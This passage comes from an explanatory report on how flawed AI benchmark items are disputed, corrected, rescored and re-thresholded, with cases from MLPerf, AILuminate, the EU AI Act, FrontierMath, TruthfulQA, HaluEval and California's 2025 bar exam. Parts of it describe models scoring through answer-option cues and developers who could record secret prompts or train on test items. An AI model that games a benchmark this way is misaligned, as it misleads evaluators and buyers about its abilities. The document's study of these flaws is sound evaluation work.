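MLPerf still reviews submissions in this way, though the calendar may have changed. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) names two people who led the review for the April 2026 results. *MLPerf Endpoints* describes a newer test of AI services, for which MLCommons planned to accept submissions continuously from the second quarter of 2026 instead of twice a year. MLCommons says that peers still review every result, but the four-week calendar starts on one shared deadline, so it would have to change if companies submit at different times.

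These objections concern how a rival ran the test. A company that thinks the test itself is wrong has to object much earlier. In the 2024 timetable, an advisory board signs off on each new benchmark about 20 weeks before submissions. The code is complete at 16 weeks, after which only bug fixes are allowed, and those stop at four weeks. Everyone therefore argues about the test before knowing their scores, which makes it harder to choose objections based on whom they would help. Working groups also try to get opinions on new benchmarks from people who won't be submitting results.

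A safety benchmark could borrow that sequence. Companies could inspect each hazard's definition, the scoring rules and a set of practice items, and raise objections by a fixed date before the official run. The padlock dispute, over whether a widely known trick counts as help with a crime, could take place at that stage without anyone revealing the official prompts.

Rivalry between companies would be a weaker check in safety testing than it is in MLPerf. In MLPerf, each company wants to expose its competitors' inflated results, so it has a motive to check suspiciously good scores. Companies have the same motive in safety testing if buyers compare grades, but they would all gain if a test of dangerous capability became easier to satisfy. If five companies voted to discard every task in which their models could break into a server, none of them would lose a sale to another. Voters' interests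 only balance if they want different things, so a safety panel would need members from outside the companies.

The 2 percent rule would also need changing, because a small correction could move a model's score on a dangerous-capability test from 74 percent to the other side of a 75 percent threshold. For a release decision, the evaluator could waive a small correction only if the result would stay on the same side of the threshold.

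MLPerf's committee keeps its discussions and decisions confidential, and its rulings don't set precedents. Members are supposed to write any lesson into the rules for the next round. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but a regulator relying on a safety score would want to know which objections the evaluator rejected and why.

### Disputing an AILuminate grade

AILuminate, from the same organisation, has no published equivalent. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a list of questions and answers about version 1.1, tells developers who disagree with an official score to send an email, as it does people who find a bug. The list gives no deadline for a reply, doesn't name who decides, and doesn't promise written reasons. Other safety benchmarks also appear to have no formal objection process, although many accept error reports through a public repository.

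Companies receive only their grades from the official test, so they can't inspect the prompts they failed. On the practice test, they can see how the grader classified each prompt. If their practice and official grades differ significantly, MLCommons offers to help work out why. This offer is sensible because the two sets of prompts should be about equally difficult. But a fault that affects both sets equally wouldn't make the grades differ, so a company would have to find it in the practice results and argue that the official results contain it too.

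MLCommons acknowledges that its grader can be wrong, and says that the large number of prompts limits the effect. More prompts reduce the effect of occasional random errors, but not the bias of a grader that is deliberately strict and fails many safe replies. Most grades compare a system with a reference built from other models, which partly corrects for strictness because the grader is strict with the reference too. This comparison doesn't help a company whose model refuses in an unusual way that the grader misclassifies.

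Suppose the grader finds that the reference gave 240 violating responses to the official test's 12,000 prompts. A system earns "Very Good" if it has fewer than half as many, so a system with 119 earns that grade and one with 125 earns only "Good". If six of those 125 judgements were wrong, the system should have earned "Very Good". The top grade, "Excellent", is even more sensitive to errors because it requires violations on fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts, regardless of how the reference performs. Twelve false judgements would keep a system that never gave an unsafe reply from earning it.

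A company that thinks the grader misread its model's refusals can't easily make its case in public. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. The rule sensibly prevents companies from running the practice test repeatedly and advertising their best grade, but it also prevents them from publishing the grader's mistakes on the practice prompts, which may be their best evidence.

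A company can avoid being graded on bad items by not taking part, but the public then learns nothing about its model from the benchmark. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an early page of results, lists three models that met the conditions for inclusion but have no grade: Grok-3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a version of Llama from NVIDIA. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. The page doesn't give the reason for each company or indicate whether any had objected to particular prompts.

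MLCommons later announced a benchmarking policy for deciding which models to test. It aimed to give developers notice and a practice test before including their systems, which would let developers look for problems with the grader before the official run.

Disputes will matter more if more people rely on the grades. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would turn benchmark results into a risk label for purchasers and other non-specialists. A buyer who sees only the label can't tell that the seller missed a better one by six disputed judgements. The announcement invited companies to give feedback on the programme's standards as they develop, but it doesn't describe how a company could contest its own label.

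### What the EU AI Act gives a provider

A company has stronger rights when a public authority acts on a test result. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose AI model for two reasons. It can check whether the provider is complying with the law, if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge this, or it can investigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most capable models may pose. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

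Before demanding access, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, but it doesn't have to. This could be the most useful stage for a company worried about bad test items, because the evaluators can still change their plans. The company could explain that a standard test scores its model's output incorrectly, or hand over results from a better test.

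Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the law under which authorities remove unsafe products from sale. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order, and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. It must also hear the company beforehand, allowing at least ten working days for a response, unless the matter is too urgent. Article 101 also requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

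These rights apply to official measures, and none of the articles mentions test items, answer keys or graders. Suppose the AI Office orders a company to restrict a model because it completed 40 of 50 hacking tasks. The company could argue that the order rests on a faulty measurement because six of the tasks contained the password, but it would need to see the tasks to do so. The text of the Act doesn't settle whether "exact grounds" must include them. The company could say they must, while the AI Office could answer that the total score and a description of the test are enough, and that releasing the tasks would make them useless for testing the next model.

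Ten working days is also a short time to examine 50 agent tasks, some of which may take a person days to complete. A developer would do better to ask during the evaluation for the logs of its model's attempts than to wait for a draft decision.

The Act gives no comparable right against a private body such as MLCommons or METR. What a company can contest there depends on the evaluator's rules and any contract between them. These articles also do not help someone who thinks a faulty item made a model look too safe. An outside researcher cannot appeal because there is no decision against her, and the provider has little reason to complain.

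### What developers know and what they want

Developers deserve a hearing because they often know things that the evaluator doesn't. SPEC, which publishes tests of computer performance, assumes in the rules for its 2026 processor benchmark that the tester knows the system better than people with only indirect contact with it. SPEC also assumes that the tester is honest, since it has no independent auditors for this benchmark, though it requires testers to make results reproducible and encourages peer review.

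An AI company's knowledge is most valuable for identifying faults in how a test was run. Suppose an evaluator limits replies to 50 words and a model's answer to the padlock prompt stops after "I understand you're locked out, and there is a known trick with the shackle". The company may find in its logs that the full reply went on to decline until the neighbour had agreed. The evaluator can confirm this by running the prompt again with a higher limit. A company can also notice that the evaluator used an outdated version of the model, or that a separate safety filter blocked the reply before the model produced it. Evaluators can check these objections without trusting the company's motives.

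It is harder to assume that a company chooses its objections honestly. Even if every item it challenges is flawed, correcting only those items can move the score further from the truth, as happens when reviewers check only failures. The evaluator should still accept good evidence from the company, but it should look for the same fault wherever it might occur, so that the company doesn't choose which scores change. For example, if a company shows that the grader misses polite refusals, the evaluator can search every model's replies for refusals that the grader missed and for polite openings that it mistook for refusals.

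Some faults affect only one item, so a search for similar cases finds nothing. The evaluator could then review a random sample of the model's passes alongside the challenged failures. Companies would probably send fewer weak objections if each one could also lose them points. They might stop sending strong ones too, so the evaluator should review the sample as a normal part of the procedure, not as a penalty for complaining.

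Rival developers and independent researchers can raise the missing objections, as they do in MLPerf, but only if they can see enough of the results to find errors.

### Secret items and the case for releasing data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should by default publish each item, the exact input the model received, the response and the score. Publishing the original item separately from the input matters in a dispute because the fault may lie in instructions or format changes the evaluator introduced rather than in the benchmark.

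The paper gives an example of an objection that nobody could have raised from total scores. One part of bAbI, an old set of simple reasoning tasks, is meant to test deduction with questions such as what Emily is afraid of, given that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The paper grouped the items by which models passed and failed them, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions in one group had the answer "sheep", and another group contained 326 questions with the answer "wolf" and only three with other answers. Part of the difference between models therefore seems to come from which animals they tend to name as frightening.

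A safety test could have the same kind of flaw if, for example, a model's results depended more on whether the expected reply was "refuse" or "comply" than on the content of the request. A company looking only at its own models' failures might see a list of unrelated mistakes. Comparing many models on every item, including the ones they passed, reveals the pattern.

The obvious objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data. The paper replies that developers must know what the items are to filter them out, and that published responses give outsiders evidence for checking whether a company did so. Both points are sound for a company that wants to avoid contamination, but they are weaker for one that wants a high score, since it would have the items and the answer keys, and outsiders may be able to show only that its results look suspicious.

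For this reason the paper also accepts secret test sets, access limited to verified people, and publication after a fixed delay. To a second objection, about the extra work, it replies that evaluators already have the responses from running the test and would mainly have to convert, check and upload them. Whoever runs the shared archive would be responsible for continuing storage, coordination and quality control.

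The more items a company sees when it challenges a result, the less of the test stays secret. If a model fails 240 of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, showing its developer those prompts and 240 that the model passed would expose 480 prompts, or 4 percent of the set. Twenty-five such reviews would expose the whole set if no two companies saw the same prompt. Models tend to fail on some of the same prompts, so it would actually take more reviews, and MLCommons has reserve prompts to replace exposed ones. Smaller tests are exposed faster. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, showing a company ten disputed tasks would expose a fifth of the test, and each replacement might take a specialist weeks to build.

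Refusing access doesn't keep the items equally secret from all developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers could record the official prompts as they arrive and use them to prepare an informed challenge, although MLCommons asks developers not to record them. A developer whose model the evaluator runs elsewhere doesn't see the prompts, so it can't prepare such a challenge.

A reviewer independent of both sides could reduce this problem. The company would describe the suspected fault and supply evidence from the practice set. The reviewer would then examine the official items and replies under a duty of confidentiality, and publish the number of items affected and the reason, but not the wording. The International Code Council has a similar process for building inspectors, who identify a question by keywords while the council looks up the text. However, an inspector has read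 the question, whereas an AI company may be guessing from practice items.

Publishing the items after a delay would let outsiders check the reviewer's decisions, but too late to solve the company's immediate problem. If the evaluator releases the items a year after the test, the model may already have a successor, and the purchaser who relied on the disputed grade will have bought a different product.

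## Correcting or removing an item and rescoring the results

Once a test developer accepts that an item is flawed, it has to decide what to do with the item and with every score that already includes it. Different remedies can give different scores for the same replies, so the developer needs to justify its choice on grounds other than whose score goes up.

### Six remedies

The last column of the table shows what the developer must have kept in order to recalculate old scores.

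| Remedy | When it fits | What rescoring needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item | The objection fails | Nothing |
| Change the key | A different answer is clearly right | Each model's reply |
| Accept several answers | Experts can defend more than one | Each model's reply |
| Credit everyone | The item is bad but the total must stay the same | Passes and failures |
| Remove the item | No answer is right, or the task is impossible | Passes and failures |
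| Rewrite the item | The topic matters and clearer wording would test it | New replies from every model |

If the padlock item has the answer key from the next row of the file, the developer corrects the key. The question about the rarest noble gas could accept both "oganesson" and "radon". But accepting a second answer makes an item easier to guess. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random would pass half the time instead of a quarter.

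Giving everyone credit for a bad question makes most sense in examinations for people, who may have lost time on it and may know only that they need 30 marks out of 40. It suits safety tests badly because it credits models for things they didn't do. In the hypothetical break-in test, crediting the model for the five dead servers would raise its score from 80 percent of the working tasks to 82 percent of all 50, making it look slightly more dangerous than the evidence supports. In a refusal test, the same credit would make every model look safer.

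Rewriting an item takes the most work. The developer could add "He doesn't know I'm doing this" to the padlock prompt to remove the doubt about the neighbour's permission. But this creates a new item that needs the same checks as any other, and the old replies can't be reused because they respond to the original prompt.

### One case worked through

On a test of 40 items, model A passes 30 and model B passes 29. Reviewers then find flaws in three items, all of which A passed and B failed.

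| Treatment of the three items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 30/40 = 75.0% | 29/40 = 72.5% |
| Remove them | 27/37 = 73.0% | 29/37 = 78.4% |
| Credit both models | 30/40 = 75.0% | 32/40 = 80.0% |
| Change the keys; B's replies match twice, A's never | 27/40 = 67.5% | 31/40 = 77.5% |

B scores higher than A under all three corrections, but A's score ranges from 67.5 to 75 percent. If a cut score lies in that range, whether A meets it depends on which correction is used.

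If a test has N items, of which k are flawed, and a model passes C of the sound ones, then

Score after removal = C/(N − k)

Score after crediting = (C + k)/N

Both scores depend only on C, so removal and crediting always rank models in the same order. Crediting gives a higher score unless the model passed every sound item, and it slightly narrows the gaps between models. Here B leads by 5.4 points after removal and 5 points after crediting. Changing the keys widens the lead to 10 points because it counts the models' replies to the three items, which the other two methods ignore. Counting those replies is useful only if the new keys are right.

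Forty items are also too few to say which model is better. After removal, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so B's lead is hardly better supported than A's was.

Removal can also change what the test covers. If the three flawed items were among four on poisons, the 37-item version would have only one item on that topic, although its name and description would stay the same. A developer that keeps reserve items, as AILuminate's does, can replace the removed items with reserves from the same row of the blueprint.

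The benchmark's developer should choose the remedy before anyone calculates its effect on the scores. The company behind model A would prefer crediting, and it could make a reasonable argument for it.

### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed with funding from OpenAI. It shows what a large revision involves, although it doesn't test safety. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point or none.

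Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a faulty checking program. It later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

Both figures were far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Users therefore had a month's warning that the current scores were unreliable.

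Version 2 appeared on June 12. The counts come from the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 203 | 338 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42 percent) had errors. This is more than the notice suggested, either because the AI-assisted review was still running in May or because people found errors it had missed. Epoch removed 5 of the 128 flawed problems in the lower tiers and 7 of the 19 in Tier 4. Epoch didn't explain the difference in the change log, but a problem that takes a specialist several days to solve is presumably also slow to repair.

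Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that models rank similarly on version 2 but all score higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first at the time, with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. A mathematician who made no mistakes but lost the point on every flawed problem would have scored 62 percent on the old Tier 4.

A general rise in scores would be expected if the errors mostly made correct answers look wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that combines figures from several secondary sources, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35 percent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 percent on the new one. The post attributes most of the increase to the correction.

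Different settings or luck in the new run probably explain part of the reported rise in GPT-5.5's score, because the rise is about as large as the correction could produce. A score of 35 percent is about 18 of 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, and then passed all 12 corrected ones, it would pass 30 of the remaining 43, or 70 percent.

Even when the rankings stay stable, the old errors can mislead anyone who relied on the scores themselves, as Epoch did in its earlier analysis. Models had solved 57 percent of the problems, and a generous allowance for further gains raised this to 70 percent. Epoch assumed that errors accounted for another 10 percent and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. But with errors in 42 percent of the problems, most of the unsolved ones could have contained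 errors.

### TruthfulQA and the cues in its answers

Correcting items one at a time doesn't help when the flaw is a pattern across the whole set. Several evaluation suites use TruthfulQA, the 817-question test of common falsehoods, as a safety benchmark. Its developers designed it for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise the same answer in different words. They later reused those answers in a multiple-choice version with one correct option and usually four or five incorrect ones.

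The paraphrased options in TruthfulQA give the answer away, because if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. Most of the wrong options involve falling in, drowning or dying, and the right one is that nothing happens. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree using such cues could in theory reach 79.6 percent accuracy without seeing the questions. His working version got about two thirds right, while random guessing would get 22 percent.

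Turner had sent the developers a draft of his post, and they published a revision on January 15, the day before the post appeared. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, replaced the long lists of options with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. They chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the intended misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. The new version has 790 questions because 27 had no suitable existing incorrect answer.

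The developers also asked whether the flaw had affected past results. They reasoned that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models would do better on the old version than the new one. Nearly all models did better on the new version, so *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* concludes that past results are likely valid.

This test is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options than with five. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75 percent with two options and 60 percent with five. If the odd-one-out trick also gives it the answer to three in ten of the questions it doesn't know, its five-option score rises by 12 points to 72 percent, which is still below its score on the new two-option version. The developers were right to recommend the new version whether or not past models had used the trick, since later ones might.

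The new version has cues of its own. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) described each answer by six features, including length, amount of hedging and number of negations. A simple statistical classifier used these features to identify the correct answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, again without the questions. Negation was the most useful cue. According to the paper's website, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones.

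Whether this is a defect is debatable. TruthfulQA asks about myths, so the correct answer is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through style.

Their remedy is to remove the pairs of answers that do most to create the pattern. Each pair gets a score

b = Σ |β|·|Δz|

Here Δz is the difference between the correct and incorrect answers on one feature, in standard deviations, and β is the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the whole dataset. If correct answers generally contain more negations, a pair whose correct answer contains two more than the incorrect one gets a high score. A pair whose incorrect answer contains more negations scores zero on that feature, because it helps to balance the dataset.

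The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, recalculates everything, and repeats. It stops when the classifier has at most a 53 percent chance of rating a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. It then restores any pair it can without exceeding that limit. This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs. For 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the smaller and full sets is 0.915, so the models stay in mostly the same order.

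Many of the 314 removed pairs probably contained a good question about a myth, and removing them left fewer questions that a truthful model should answer with a denial. Rewriting could have kept these pairs, for instance by starting more of the false answers with "No", but then someone would have to check the truth of each new sentence. Removing pairs also deals only with the six chosen features. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained to answer from the options alone, reached 83 percent on the two-option version.

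*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends dropping the answer options. The model replies in its own words, and another AI model decides whether the reply matches the reference answer. This removes any clues in the options but makes the score depend on an AI grader. Several models changed rank when the researchers tried it. For TruthfulQA, the change would be close to a return to the original design.

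### Repairs that add new faults

How serious such cues are depends on how a model uses them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) points out that a model may infer the question from the options and then answer it properly. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling. The paper's tool therefore reports a shortcut only if AI models answer correctly from the options alone and guess the wrong question. For TruthfulQA, this reduces the share of suspect items from 83 percent to 6 percent. The 6 percent figure may be an underestimate, because a model can guess the question correctly and still choose the answer by its style.

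BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of each item and checks the item against 19 rules from nursing education for writing multiple-choice questions. The rules cover faults such as vague wording, implausible wrong options and more than one correct answer. Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA items online. Items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke 44 percent of the rules on average. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, over 90 percent of the items appeared to break at least two rules, a level that educators consider unacceptable. Benchmarks based on real student examinations had far fewer writing faults, but more of their items were online.

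These counts are estimates by AI models. The best single model at detecting writing faults agreed with human judgements on 82 percent of decisions, but always answering "no fault" would have agreed on 74 percent.

Removing the items that broke two or more rules changed the ranking of ten models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Random subsets of the same size changed the order less. However, *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) notes that the remaining items may also differ in content and difficulty, so the writing faults may not have caused the changes. Moore also worked on BenchMarker, which makes his caution more credible.

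Balepur and colleagues then examined benchmarks that other researchers had revised. Each revision had its intended effect, but two also made something worse.

| Revised benchmark | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag, from HellaSwag | Items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4% | Grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79% |
| MMLU-Pro, from MMLU | Average model accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as intended | "Wrong" options that are actually correct rose from 10% to 22% |

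For MMLU-Pro, AI models wrote extra wrong options to make the questions harder. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the answer is "zero". An added option reads "does not change", which means the same thing. Models now split between the two, so accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to physics. The quickest fix is to accept both answers, which the developer can do by rescoring the stored replies.

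Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI models could repair items. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B questions from TruthfulQA and the faults BenchMarker had found in them, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more faults fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent. Between 26 and 32 percent of the corrected items had no faults, but 56 to 68 percent had at least one new fault.

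Moore and Diana point out that BenchMarker counted the faults and that no expert checked the repairs. False alarms could account for much of the result. For example, an item might break three of the 19 rules, and the checker might wrongly report a breach of each of the other 16 rules 5 percent of the time. Even a perfect rewrite would then appear to have a new fault 56 percent of the time, if the false alarms are independent. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to trust unsupervised repairs.

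Studies with human judges have been small, and their results are mixed. Moore and Diana describe work by Firoozi and colleagues (2025), in which an AI system revised 20 economics questions. Experts found 17 of the revisions free of faults, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In a study by Iembo and colleagues (2026), ten outside judges found no significant overall improvement in 36 revised questions, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions. A repaired safety item therefore needs a reviewer who compares the old and new wording without knowing which is which, and who checks that both test the same thing.

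### Change logs and old scores

Any change that could alter a score calls for a new version number. Epoch's log gives the date and the number of problems corrected and removed, and Epoch keeps version 1 available. For a public test, the log can also give each item's identifier, the old and new keys and the reason for the change. The developer of a secret test can't reveal that much but can still publish counts by topic and type of flaw. Moore and Diana recommend that an item keep the same identifier in every dataset that includes it.

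Tracing items matters more when other benchmarks have copied them. HaluEval tests whether models recognise invented answers. In its question-answering part, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from that part. Namjoo and colleagues found that answer style predicts the labels almost as well in the copied items as in the originals. A correction to HaluEval won't fix the copies in HaluBench unless someone can trace them.

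Old scores then need to be updated. Otherwise, a leaderboard could show model A's 75 percent on the 40-item test beside model B's 78.4 percent on the 37-item test, even though A's score on the 37-item test is 73 percent.

Removing or crediting an item requires only a table of passes and failures. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves such a table for the original multiple-choice version, with 817 items and 150 models, so anyone can remove suspect items and recalculate every score without running a model. This kind of table can't be used to rescore items after a change to the answer key because it doesn't show which option each model chose. To rescore agent tasks with corrected tests, the developer needs the model's finished work, such as the code it wrote.

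Rewriting an item requires new runs, and a model may by chance pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If it has a 50% chance of passing each of ten of the 40 items, two complete runs will typically differ by about two items, or over 5 percentage points, even if the test is unchanged. Running only the rewritten items avoids most of this variation, provided the company still offers exactly the same model. If the company has updated the model, the combined score would mix results from two versions, so the developer should rerun the whole test and label the result with the new model's name and date.

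If an old model is no longer available, its score can stay on record with a clear label. MLCommons requires people who cite results from deprecated (no longer supported) versions of AILuminate to call them obsolete. This is a good rule for purchasers, who might otherwise read a grade from an old version as a current one. The grade still accurately describes how the system did on that version of the test.

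### Linking versions through common items

Evaluators can use unchanged items to compare results across versions of a benchmark. After a small revision, they only need to count each model's correct answers on those items. Version 2 of FrontierMath left 203 problems unchanged, so Epoch can use them to compare a model that took only version 1 with one that took only version 2.

When a developer replaces most of the items, the common ones may be too few to give a precise score. Item response theory can use them to put both versions on one scale instead. Suppose two versions of a test share 40 items and different models took each version. The developer fits a Rasch model to each set of results, with zero set at the average ability of the models in that set. The common items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The items are identical, so they look easier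 only because the second group of models is more able. The difference is the correction:

θ on the old scale = θ on the new scale + (0.2 − (−0.3)) = θ on the new scale + 0.5

A model with an ability of 1.0 on the new version therefore has an ability of 1.5 on the old scale, which puts it ahead of a model that got 1.3 on the old version. In the two-parameter model, the two scales may also have units of different sizes, so the developer has to estimate a multiplier too.

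The method depends on the common items working the same way both times, and AI tests can easily break this condition. If the common items have leaked into training data, the second group passes them more often, and their average difficulty on the new scale might fall to −0.8. The correction then becomes 1.0 instead of 0.5, and every newer model looks more able than it is, or safer if the test measures refusal. The developer can drop common items whose difficulty has shifted much more than the rest from the calculation, but this doesn't help if all of them leaked.

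Equating is a stronger kind of link, which makes scores from two versions interchangeable. It requires both versions to measure the same construct about equally reliably. Two sets of AILuminate prompts drawn at random from the same pool might qualify. The old and new TruthfulQA probably don't, because the old one partly measures skill at eliminating options. A conversion table could predict a model's score on one version from its score on the other, but it couldn't turn a score inflated by elimination into a measure of truthfulness.

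### When to retire a benchmark

Whether to retire a benchmark depends on more than its share of flawed items. FrontierMath stayed in use despite errors in 42 percent of its problems because Epoch could correct most of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which had an estimated 30 percent of its tasks broken. A benchmark with no active maintainer may deserve retirement at a much lower error rate, since nobody will correct the known errors or any found later.

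If four of the 100 answer keys in a saturated benchmark are wrong and the best models score 95 to 97, the differences between their scores may mostly reflect which models happened to match the wrong keys. Correcting the four items would leave almost no difference to measure. The benchmark can still serve as a routine check that a new model hasn't become worse.

A flaw may also be too widespread to fix by removing items. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, nearly every invented answer is longer than nearly every accurate one, so removing every item whose answer can be guessed from length would leave very few. Turner advised people to stop using both HaluEval and the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

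The two-option TruthfulQA is a closer case. Its developers note that the most generally capable models now often score highest, whereas in 2021 larger models tended to be less truthful. They argue that this doesn't make the test useless, because training may have made models across the industry more truthful, so that they now differ mainly in capability. In comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one developer acknowledged that the test contains mistakes, as almost all such benchmarks do, and said the team would change various things if it were building the test in 2025. Nearly half of the items BenchMarker sampled were also online. The test can probably still show that a model has become much less truthful, but it is a poor basis for saying that one leading model is more truthful than another.

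A developer that retires a benchmark should announce the date and the reason, and keep the items and results for people who need to check old claims. It also helps to run several models on both the old test and its replacement while those models are still available.

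## Resetting pass marks and safety thresholds after items change

After removing bad items and rescoring every model, a developer still has to check the cut score, which was based on the old items. If an exam loses four easy questions, the remaining questions are harder on average, so a candidate has to be slightly better to reach the same percentage.

### The Angoff method

Certifiers can't simply declare 70 percent a pass, since 70 percent takes more skill on a hard exam than on an easy one. Many of them use a method that William Angoff described in 1971, partly in a footnote. A panel of experts agrees on a description of the barely qualified candidate, someone just good enough to practise. Each expert then estimates, for every item, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The certifier averages the experts' estimates for each item and adds up the averages:

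Cut score = Σ p̄ᵢ

Here p̄ᵢ is the average estimate for item i. Suppose five experts estimate 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 for a question about insulin doses. The average is 0.70, so the question adds 0.7 of a mark to the cut score. In a common variant, the experts then see one another's estimates, and sometimes real candidates' results, and can revise their own.

Suppose the average estimates on a 50-item exam add up to 34, or 68 percent. Reviewers later remove four faulty items with estimates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. These add up to 3.6, so 30.4 marks remain for the other 46 items.

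| Rule after the removal | Calculation | Correct answers needed out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the remaining estimates | 34 − 3.6 = 30.4 | 31 |
| Keep the old percentage | 68% of 46 = 31.3 | 32 |
| Keep the old mark | 34 | 34 |

Only the first rule keeps the standard the panel set. The other two would fail a candidate with 31 correct answers, although the panel expected a barely qualified person to get slightly fewer than that.

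Keeping the old percentage can also be too lenient. If the four faulty items had been hard, with estimates adding up to 1.8, the new cut score would be 32.2 and candidates would need 33 correct answers. Someone with 32 out of 46 (69.6 percent) would then fail, although 68 percent was enough to pass the original exam. Coscarelli, Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty with exams that a computer assembles at random from a question bank. Each version can have its own cut score, and anyone but a psychometrician would struggle to explain why 82 percent passed on one version and 83 percent failed on another.

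Other remedies need different adjustments. If the certifier credits everyone for the four easy items instead of removing them, each one adds a full mark to the cut score, which becomes 34.4, or 35 correct answers out of 50. If the certifier changes an answer key, the experts have to rate the item again, because their original estimate was based on the wrong answer.

Certifiers may not need ratings for every item. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow cite research suggesting that a panel's cut score for a whole test can be reproduced from a random sample of its items. But this doesn't justify keeping the old percentage pass mark after a correction, because faulty items are not a random sample.

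The contrasting groups method starts from test-takers instead of items. Supervisors who know the candidates' work sort them into qualified and unqualified, and the certifier puts the cut score where the two groups' score distributions cross. After a correction, the certifier rescores everyone without the bad items and finds the new crossing point. No one has to imagine a barely qualified candidate, but the result depends on how well the supervisors judged the real ones.

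### California's February 2025 bar examination

People who set a pass mark often have to consider more than the items. In February 2025, about 4,200 people took California's licensing exam for lawyers, which included 200 new multiple-choice questions. The State Bar, which runs the exam, wanted to let candidates take it remotely, but the national body that had supplied its questions didn't allow that. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar gave itself six months to develop and check the replacements, while the national body may take up to three years for its own.

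The State Bar bought 117 questions from Kaplan, a test-preparation company, and took 54 from its own exam for first-year law students. When staff noticed that some legal topics had too few questions, they asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's psychometric consultant, to write more. ACS drafted them with ChatGPT, and 29 appeared on the exam, but the staff didn't tell the State Bar's leadership.

During the exam, the testing platform froze and crashed for many candidates. Some also complained about typing errors, questions with several correct answers, and questions that they believed AI had written.

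According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed that April, at least one expert checked every question for legal accuracy before the exam. But in the final review, an expert identified possible errors in six questions after the State Bar had uploaded them and could no longer revise them. The California State Auditor found that this review took place 12 days before the exam. The review also found 60 smaller faults, which the State Bar also left uncorrected.

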